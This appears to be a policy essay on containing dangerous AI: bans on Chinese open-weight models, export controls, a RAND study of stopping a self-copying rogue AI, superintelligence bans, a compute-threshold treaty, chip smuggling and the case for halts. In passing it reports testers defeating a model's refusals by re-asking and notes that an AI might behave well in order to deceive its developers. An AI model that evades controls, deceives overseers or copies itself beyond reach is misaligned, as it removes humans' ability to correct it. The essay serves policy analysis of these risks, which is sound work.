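The House report concerns what a government can do once foreign open-weight models are in wide use at home. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families, and the coding company Cursor built one of its own models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August, 60% of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. These figures don't include models that companies run on their own computers. Price is a large part of the Chinese models' appeal, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much to use.

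The chairs compare the models to telecoms equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment, and officials could at least locate it. A model is harder to trace because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without telling customers where it came from.

The report makes 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want to stop organisations from using federal cybersecurity grants to buy the models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists a proposed "AI bill of materials", a record of the models inside a product. This would help most with tracing, because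 a hospital, for example, has to know it has a model before it can remove it.

An order made public in October barred federal civilian agencies from using models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

Such measures can protect American companies from hidden flaws in a model, or depending on a supplier that might raise its prices or cut them off. But they do little to contain the model, because they apply to buyers who obey the law. In September and October, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on buying DeepSeek's models would not have stopped the attacker.

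The chairs' main remedy for dependence, a national programme to build American open-weight models, may make containment harder. The programme would include lawful access to American frontier models for training. Uren thinks building a domestic alternative is a great idea, and that the report is vague about the security risks of Chinese models. A good American alternative would probably win customers. But if it helped open models catch up with closed ones, blocking a closed model would withhold an ability for less time.

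### China's draft export controls

China's government is the best placed to control the leading open-weight models before their release. On October 16, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export-control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need licences. Exporters had to start registering exports of all 40 immediately, while the ministries took comments on the draft.

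The controls would cover the core technology of models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could threaten interests such as national security or public safety. The model would also need to have at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* gives Kimi K3 as an example of a model of that size. Putting a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export.

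The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Recalling it would have been futile anyway. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry promises automatic licences for other exports involving open-source AI, so they could go ahead once the exporter had registered. If so, the government would learn that a developer was about to publish a dangerous model but would not normally stop it. ChinaTalk says it is still unclear what counts as exporting a model.

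The commerce ministry justified the draft partly by citing the danger that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI to write malicious code. That is a reason to control open release more strictly than sales to known customers, yet the draft treats open-source exports more leniently, probably because publishing weights has won Chinese companies users around the world. The House chairs mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, so this leniency may not last.

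A developer can also restrict access to a model voluntarily. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Its weights were public by October. The delay gave defenders a head start, but Z.ai alone decided how long it would last.

### The precedent of encryption software

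Governments have tried to control dangerous software files before. In the early 1990s, the United States classified strong encryption software as a weapon, so exporting it required a licence. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program that encrypted email well enough to frustrate intelligence agencies. It soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 for a possible export violation and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then people around the world were using PGP, and a conviction would not have removed it from their computers.

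The licensing rules also faced a First Amendment challenge. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the government told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 in 1999 that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the ruling, and the government loosened its rules in 2000 before the court decided. Bernstein's argument would be harder to make for a model's weights, because people can't read ideas in those numbers as programmers can in source code.

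Through most of the 1990s, American companies sold weaker encryption abroad than at home because they could not risk breaking export controls. The controls restrained companies with products to sell much more than they restrained people sharing a free program. The same will probably be true of a ban on Chinese models.

The comparison with PGP fails because frontier models cost far more to build and run. One programmer could write PGP, and it ran on an ordinary home computer. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a government has far fewer developers to watch. Running one also takes expensive hardware. Nvidia's Rubin R200 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the terabyte of weights in the earlier example would take at least four. Someone who downloads such a model but has no powerful computer can do little with it unless they rent one, and the rental company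 can refuse.

This advantage shrinks as small models improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year or less. The gap may be larger now. Tom's Hardware reports that Qwen 3.8-27B, one of the stronger models that people can often run locally, scored 20 on the index where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

### The case for open release

AISI also describes benefits of open weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company. Users can adapt the model to their own work, and no provider can change or withdraw their copy. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work. Since the Fable 5 shutdown, protection from a foreign government's order has also been an advantage.

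Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but it has also experienced such an attack.

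Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, so Delangue overstates the benefit. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital cannot. He thinks developers should keep dangerous abilities out of open releases. Safeguards are a poor substitute, since users can strip them from an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars, according to the House chairs. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

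The danger also depends on what people can already download. Amazon published Ergo four weeks after Moonshot published the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Ergo probably gave attackers little that they lacked. The first open model to reach a dangerous level would give them something new, and its release cannot be undone. A reasonable rule would leave most open models alone and require tests and a delay for the few that are clearly ahead of every other open model in a dangerous ability. The American review would need to change to do this, since it reportedly excludes open-weight models.

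### A model running outside anyone's control

If a model copied itself and kept running without an operator, a court would have no one it could order to delete the copies. Governments would have to find and stop them themselves. In a November 2025 paper, Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND Corporation, studied three ways of doing this. He considered only options that the United States could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

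The first is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, which would produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area. The second is to shut down the global internet, so that the AI could not spread or communicate. The third is to send specialised AI programs to find and disable the rogue one.

According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found all three options unreliable and likely to cause terrible damage. A nuclear detonation could lead another country to retaliate. The news site 112.ua notes that the internet has so many cables and alternative routes that disconnecting it may be practically impossible. Even a partial shutdown would stop payments and hospital systems. An AI that could hunt another across the world's computers would itself have to spread widely, and its makers would need to be sure they could stop it.

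Vermeer did not consider local measures, which would probably be more useful against an AI that had reached only a few places. Network operators could isolate infected systems, and data centres could cut off the computers running the copies. States would also have to find out what had happened. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing the president's senior security advisers found they needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. A government that mistook such an attack for a rival state's might start a war.

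Copies of a large model would be easier to find because each would need several advanced chips, and most such chips are in data centres whose owners can turn them off. But the owners may not know what a customer is running, or that the customer is an AI paying with a stolen credit card. The customer checks in California's vetoed SB 1047 would not have solved this, because they would have applied only to customers who used enough computing power to train a frontier model, and running a copy takes far less.

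## Proposals to ban or halt superintelligence, and the record of chip controls

Once outsiders have a dangerous model's weights, a government can do little to get them back. Some people therefore want the law to stop companies from building the most dangerous models. They worry most about superintelligence, which usually means AI that surpasses people at nearly every mental task, because it could cause a permanent, worldwide loss of control. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, drafted an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence everywhere. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban it in the United States.

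### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Under the bill, an AI system is superintelligent if it exceeds human performance across most domains, or if it could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This definition comes from the sponsors' September 23 announcement, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Sanders and Casar's short summary from earlier that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a wider definition that included AI that matched people across "a broad range of domains or tasks" and AI that someone could easily modify to do so.

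The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits and that any one of them makes a system illegal. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and a system modifying its own functions.

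Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with one of these traits, even inside the company that built it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a company keep training and testing a dangerous model. The ban on possession would presumably apply to an American who had downloaded an open-weight model with a listed trait, though officials would have to find the copy to enforce it.

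Development of other advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit a plan to the department before developing an advanced model and get its approval before releasing one. The department would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of scientists would advise the department.

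People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Unlike fines, these penalties can deter even a company with little money. But they also give a company a strong reason to hide any banned trait it finds in its own model, unless the law spares companies that report promptly.

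When the sponsors introduced the bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

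A British bill, also from September, defines its terms differently. The nonprofit ControlAI drafted it and Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, introduced it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can displace, subvert or get around human authorities. The state would monitor and restrict its "precursors", the resources used to build such a system. Officials can measure these resources before training starts, but can test for most of the traits in the American bill only once a model exists. Private members' bills like Sobel's rarely become law without the government's support.

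### Casar's narrower ban

In early November Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same. The day before, METR, the nonprofit that had investigated OpenAI's July incident, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Casar then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican votes.

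When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill. But Reason notes that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

A ban on automated AI research would be hard to define because AI has taken over research gradually. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) describes a September paper from a University of Cambridge programme, with 22 authors from companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research that AI did with little human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. A ban that covered only research with no people involved would have allowed all of this, while a ban on any use of AI that speeds up research would outlaw ordinary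 coding assistants.

The Cambridge paper recommends measures short of a ban. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, and independent auditors would work inside some of them, as officials already do at American banks and nuclear plants. Governments could limit how far a model may advance in a given period, and arrange with data centres to pause particular projects. These rules don't require anyone to decide exactly when assistance becomes self-improvement, so they look more workable than Casar's ban, though that could change if a text of the ban is published.

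They would have to work quickly. The paper estimates that, if nothing gets in the way, AI progress could be ten times faster in about a year and a half. At that speed, companies would make as much progress during a 30-day government review as they now make in ten months. The paper also lists factors that could slow progress, including shortages of data and computing power and the three months or more it takes to train a large model.

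### The draft international agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form an executive council, which could later admit others, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The agreement would set three levels of training:

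- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs the coalition's approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10^22, there are no restrictions on the amount of computation.

The ban would start at a tenth of the computation that triggers the EU's extra duties and a hundredth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. It would have forbidden training some models that were already behind the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could still use existing models, and developers could still build AI for narrow purposes such as driving cars.

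To enforce these limits, the coalition would need to know where the world's AI chips are. The agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent computing power, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would find existing chips through compulsory reports, sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, spying and challenge inspections of suspicious sites. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because few companies make them.

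Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing, most importantly whether they are training a new model or running an old one. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips so that it could allow more uses with fewer visits.

Some arithmetic explains the 16-chip limit. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and training might use half of that capacity. Sixteen of them would reach the ban on training in

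10^24 / (16 × 0.5 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds,

or about four years. They would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 in two weeks. The rule therefore accepts that people may secretly train small models, and relies on the slowness of a small cluster to prevent large ones. Someone could try to link 100 such clusters over the internet, which would cut the four years to about two weeks if the connections didn't slow the work down. In practice they would, but inspectors would still have to look for groups of small sites working together.

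The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods. It would last until the dangers had passed, which could take decades. The conditions for ending it might include a record, over several years, of solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

A state that refused to join would first lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would use diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work.

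### The case for stopping

The case for the draft agreement starts with training, which sets a model's weights automatically, so nobody can read the model's goals in those numbers or edit them by hand. Developers already fail to stop their models from lying, cheating on tasks and giving in to jailbreaks. Scher and colleagues think developers are even less likely to succeed in controlling a system that is cleverer than they are. After one failure, there might be no opportunity to try again.

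They add that the argument doesn't require certainty. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

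The sponsors of the American bill make a similar case. Sanders compared AI companies to drivers racing towards a cliff, who need to brake and not just ease off the accelerator. He and Casar cited the summer's break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Some AI company employees endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

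The probability is the weakest part of this case because it comes from a survey of opinions about something nobody has observed, whereas engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from tests of its parts and records of past failures. The summer's break-ins are better evidence that companies cannot fully contain their current models, but those losses of control were local and people ended them. They make a permanent loss of control more believable but don't establish how likely it is. Someone who thought the probability was 1% would still have reason to want strong precautions, though perhaps not a worldwide halt lasting decades.

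### Would the ban catch today's models?

The American bill's definitions are very broad. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw the models frontier laboratories have now.

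Casar would answer that this is partly the intention. He has said that the bill would immediately halt some dangerous abilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of people, but would not pause all AI systems. He also hopes AI will lead to medical breakthroughs. These aims are consistent, but the list of traits suits them poorly. Almost any chatbot can deceive someone if a user asks it to bluff in a card game, and an agent that edits its own settings file arguably modifies its own functions. If courts read those traits literally, a hospital's booking assistant could be illegal.

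The criminal penalties make the bill's breadth more serious because they cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Before training a model, a developer can't be sure what it will be able to do. Prosecutors would normally have to prove that managers knew of a serious risk and ignored it, but every large developer now knows that a more capable model may be better at hacking. The bill could fix much of this by setting a threshold for each trait, such as a score on a hacking test, below which a system is legal.

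Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, argued in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a permanent ban on superhuman AI goes too far, pays too little attention to the harm AI does now, and is naive about how hard it is to measure a system's abilities. He preferred Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would let a company build systems that combine greater intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority "with high assurance" that it could control them.

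Aguirre's version would put the burden of proof on the company, as drug licensing does. It might stop the same projects as the ban for many years, because nobody can yet show high assurance. But it would give companies a reason to fund control research, since success would earn them permission to build. Under the ban, they would first have to persuade Congress to change the law. This incentive makes Aguirre's wording better, though it needs an authority that can tell real assurance from a good presentation.

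The MIRI agreement counts operations, so it mostly avoids arguments about traits. Scher and colleagues write that if a model that could substantially automate AI development already existed, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would need more invasive measures. Their draft mainly restricts training. It may already be out of date, because since they wrote it, the share of research at Anthropic that AI does with little supervision has reached about a quarter.

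### Rivals who do not join

If only the United States stops, companies elsewhere can continue. Marcus said the American bill would guarantee that the country is left behind. Trump expressed the same worry when he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The MIRI researchers agree that a unilateral halt would achieve little. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, which is consistent with the measured lags of Chinese open-weight models. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up within a couple of years.

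The sponsors reply that their bill directs the government to seek agreements with other countries and to use export controls in the meantime. Casar also rejects the idea that American companies should have no binding rules until a treaty exists. He said no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

People who disagree about the race to build superintelligence often disagree about whether anyone could control it. If the first country to build it could control it, being second might mean living under a rival's power, and stopping alone would be reckless. If nobody could control it, the country that built it would be harmed along with everyone else, and an American halt would at least remove one of the projects that could end badly. The second view removes the main reason for hurrying, but a unilateral halt would still not be enough, because a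 Chinese superintelligence would be just as dangerous to Americans.

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in Washington the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Representative Ro Khanna urged the two leaders to agree on basic inspections and safety standards. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal but did not endorse the bill, saying a more measured approach was necessary. The MIRI draft also allows for smaller steps, starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding restrictions as political support grows.

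### Who would hold the power?

Both proposals would give a few officials control over a technology that many people expect to transform the economy. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* warns that the new American department would decide which advanced systems could proceed, and that politicians could influence its decisions. The Cambridge paper warns that badly designed limits on automated research could likewise let a government hold back every company except its favourite. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June makes it easy to imagine an official using such a power against a company the White House dislikes.

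Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative would concentrate power even more. If a private company built a superintelligence and managed to control it, they write, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in history. They think governments could limit abuse of the agreement by defining its powers narrowly, sharing control among several countries and publishing what inspectors do. They point out that states already inspect nuclear plants and restrict publication of some nuclear research.

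This is a fair reply to someone who wants no rules at all. It is less convincing against someone who prefers licensing with published criteria and appeals to a judge, because licensing would also limit companies. The agreement would also concentrate power, since its executive council would begin with two governments. Washington and Beijing could forbid the project of a researcher in Brazil without giving her any say in the decision. Adding members would help, but the draft lets only a small number of states change the rules so that they can respond quickly.

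### Force as a last resort

The phrase "other means at their disposal" presumably covers sabotage, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bombing a data centre. Scher and colleagues compare these measures to past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements. Such interventions have not always stopped weapons programmes. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq, and Iraq went on to pursue a larger weapons programme in secret.

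Threats of force would also be least believable where they mattered most. The coalition might destroy a data centre in a small state without starting a major war, but it would be far more hesitant to attack one in a country with nuclear weapons. If the United States or China broke the agreement, the other would have to choose between war, sanctions and resuming its own work.

The draft is meant to make force unnecessary by keeping chips away from states that refuse. How well that works depends on how long a state would need to build superintelligence after openly breaking the agreement. If the coalition destroyed existing chips and chip factories, a state might need ten years or more to build what it lacked, leaving plenty of time for diplomacy. But the draft lets countries keep their chips so that people can keep using current AI. A country with a large stock of chips could seize its own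 data centres and start training within days. The MIRI researchers acknowledge this trade-off and hope that strong monitoring and political will would be enough.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The closest thing to a trial of chip tracking is the American effort to keep advanced chips out of China, whose export restrictions date from October 2022. A year later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, forecast that buyers linked to China could smuggle in thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year. CNAS (2023) simulated the two most likely large-scale smuggling routes and assumed that funding for BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would stay roughly the same.

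Smuggling probably grew beyond that. Gregory Allen, an expert on AI policy, told the House science committee in 2025 that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but that industry sources said it was under way by early 2024. He cited journalists at The Information who had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks. Each network provided evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. At about $31,000 per H100, the price implied by the MIRI figures, $100 million would buy 3,200 chips, or 200 times the number the agreement would allow at an unmonitored site. Smugglers charge more, so the real number was smaller.

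CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate comes from a probability model that extrapolated from known cases, and the range is wide because so little is known about the others. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI, though the share could have been from 1% to 40%.

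For a newer estimate covering a longer period, Epoch AI added up allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. That was a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have imported legally or made itself. The figure may be too high, because most of the allegations have not been proved in court, or too low, because it leaves out smuggling that nobody noticed. Epoch also estimated the size of the resale market from reports of the number of vendors and their sales, but it took part of that estimate from the CNAS work, so the two are not fully independent.

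Whether these numbers count as failure depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to slow down Chinese companies, a policy that lets through an extra 10% or 25% of computing power may still be useful. A halt on superintelligence is much less forgiving. Take the lowest CNAS figure, and suppose that one developer had all 10,000 chips, each as fast as an H100. The developer would pass the agreement's limit in

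10^24 / (10,000 × 0.5 × 10^15) = 200,000 seconds,

or a little over two days. The MIRI researchers make the same point when they write that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not from their share of the total.

The agreement would have one big advantage over export controls because China would be a party to it. American officials now try to keep chips out of a country whose government has little reason to help. Under the agreement, Beijing would want to find hidden chips in its own territory, at least if it believed that they endangered China too. But if the Chinese or American government decided to cheat, it could hide chips much better than a smuggler can. Large sites would still be hard to conceal because they use so much power. Ten thousand H100s in servers draw about 13 megawatts, enough for thousands of homes. Small sites would be easier to hide, since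 16 H100s use about as much power as a few electric ovens.

### Catching smugglers and locating chips

Prosecutors have caught some smugglers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At $31,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, less than 4% of CNAS's median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 alone. On the same day, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. The US government has since tightened Chinese access to advanced chips again. These changes make it harder to judge how well the controls work, because the rules on which sales are legal keep changing.

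BIS has few people to check where chips end up. In 2025 it reportedly had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, although Southeast Asia is one of the main smuggling routes. More inspectors would help only if they could trust what they saw. Allen described smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection and put copies of the serial numbers from servers already sent to China on other servers. An inspector who only compared labels with a list would have found nothing missing. Surprise visits and electronic checks of each chip's identity would make this harder.

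The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require companies to equip advanced chips with location verification before exporting them. One method is for a trusted server to send a chip a coded question and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in China. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. To make it seem closer, someone would have to steal the secret key the chip uses to answer and give it to a machine near the server.

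A location check does not show what a chip is doing, and it would do little about chips already smuggled. Scher and colleagues consider remote checks immature and note that an owner could refuse to install the software, so they want inspectors to find the chips first. Location checks would make export controls cheaper to enforce, but a halt would also need people inside the data centres. Neither method would address a Chinese company legally renting chips in another country, a gap Congress is trying to close with bills on remote access.

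### How better algorithms weaken a compute threshold

Even if inspectors found every chip, a limit on computation would weaken over time. Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so the same ability takes fewer operations each year. If an ability takes *C* operations today, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* every year, then after *t* years it takes

*C* / *r*^*t*.

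Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a rate they take from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, after three years. A law that covered only models above 10^26 would then miss a model just as capable as the ones it was written for. To keep up, legislators would have to cut the threshold to a third every year. After three years, it would be slightly below the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, and the law would cover many more companies.

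The threefold annual rate is uncertain and may now be too low, because Ho and colleagues measured progress before AI did much of the research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, but it did not measure training efficiency, so its finding can't simply replace the older figure. If efficiency also improved twice as fast, each year would bring two years of gains, and the requirement would fall ninefold a year. The table shows how much the rate matters for an ability that takes 10^26 operations today.

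| Yearly fall in computation needed | After one year | After three years | Time until it falls below 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 6.6 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| Ninefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |

Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Regulators who planned for a steady decline could suddenly find their threshold far too high. An entirely new approach to AI might need so little computation that counting chips would be useless.

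The American bill avoids this problem because it bans abilities regardless of how much computation they take. But officials can't measure abilities in a data centre, so they would probably still use computation to decide where to look.

The MIRI agreement would restrict AI research as well as chips. Inspectors would check that developers of medium-sized models used only approved training methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. MIRI's researchers think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers among them. They say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to keep the limits on chips meaningful.

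Without that restriction, the 16-chip rule would fail fairly soon. Today a hidden cluster of that size would need four years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same cluster could train an equally capable model in under two months. Each year, inspectors would have to search for smaller clusters, and eventually for ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

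But research is harder to inspect than chips. A few people can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard, and a state could employ them in secret. As AI does more of the research, a list of qualified researchers will also cover less of the work. A developer could run an existing model on legally held chips and ask it for better training methods, and an inspector who checked only for training runs would not detect this.

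## Whether a temporary halt counts as safety

A halt on frontier AI would become harder to enforce every year, so most halts would eventually end, either because governments lifted them or because somebody broke them. Halts are meant to prevent a permanent, worldwide loss of control, and people disagree about whether delaying that loss by a few years makes anyone safer.

### Three views of a halt

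One view is that a temporary halt provides safety for as long as it lasts. Nobody can lose control of a superintelligence that hasn't been built, and eight billion people get to live through the years of the halt. We judge other protections this way. For example, we still value a vaccine that wears off after ten years for the protection it gives until then.

Another view is that a halt counts as safety only if people use the time to reduce the danger. If companies build the same system with the same flaws five years later, the halt has only delayed the catastrophe.

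The strictest view is that only a lasting solution counts as safety. Such a solution could be a reliable method of AI alignment or a permanent way to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

The June order against Anthropic kept Fable 5 offline for less than three weeks, and the model came back with a better safeguard against one jailbreak. The order improved safety a little under either of the looser views, but not under the strictest.

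### Yudkowsky's deadline

In 2022, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for the strictest view. In MIRI's revised text of *AGI Ruin*, he argues that people have to solve the problem before a deadline and get it right on the first try.

Yudkowsky sees a deadline because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, which lets weaker and weaker groups build a dangerous system. He supposes that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth.

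The first try matters because developers can learn from a weak system's mistakes but not from a mistake that kills everyone. Yudkowsky also expects many problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous. For example, only a sufficiently clever AI would think of behaving well to deceive its developers. Developers might therefore spend extra years studying weaker systems and still miss the problems that matter most.

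He thinks the task is possible in principle. He writes that people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

This is a strong argument against treating a halt as the whole plan, but it does not show that delay is worthless. Yudkowsky writes that the deadline and the single try would each be a terrible challenge alone, so postponing the deadline must help somewhat. MIRI's 2025 draft agreement is an attempt at his exception, since it would restrict both chips and research. He disagrees with people who favour a shorter halt mainly about how much anyone could learn in the added time. He may have overestimated the length of the deadline, since open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by months.

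### What extra time could buy

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied to people who dismissed a slowdown because it could not last forever. Grace thinks they habitually treat any finite delay as if it were zero.

Suppose an enormous effort achieved a halt of only a couple of years. Each year would provide eight billion person-years, and only a tiny fraction of that time would have to go into useful work. Relations between rival countries might improve. The public might also change its mind, as people did about Covid in February 2020, and then support extending a one-year halt.

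Grace also doubts that a halt can last only a couple of years. She lists valuable technologies that regulation or public disapproval has held back for much longer. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The example shows that restraint can last for decades and how much harm it can do.

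Whether countries would keep to a halt depends on what they could gain by breaking it. Grace uses a simple game with two players, who could be countries. Building AI costs one unit. If anyone builds it, there is a probability *p* that both players lose ten units. If they survive, a player that built alone takes ten units from the other. A player that builds alone can therefore expect

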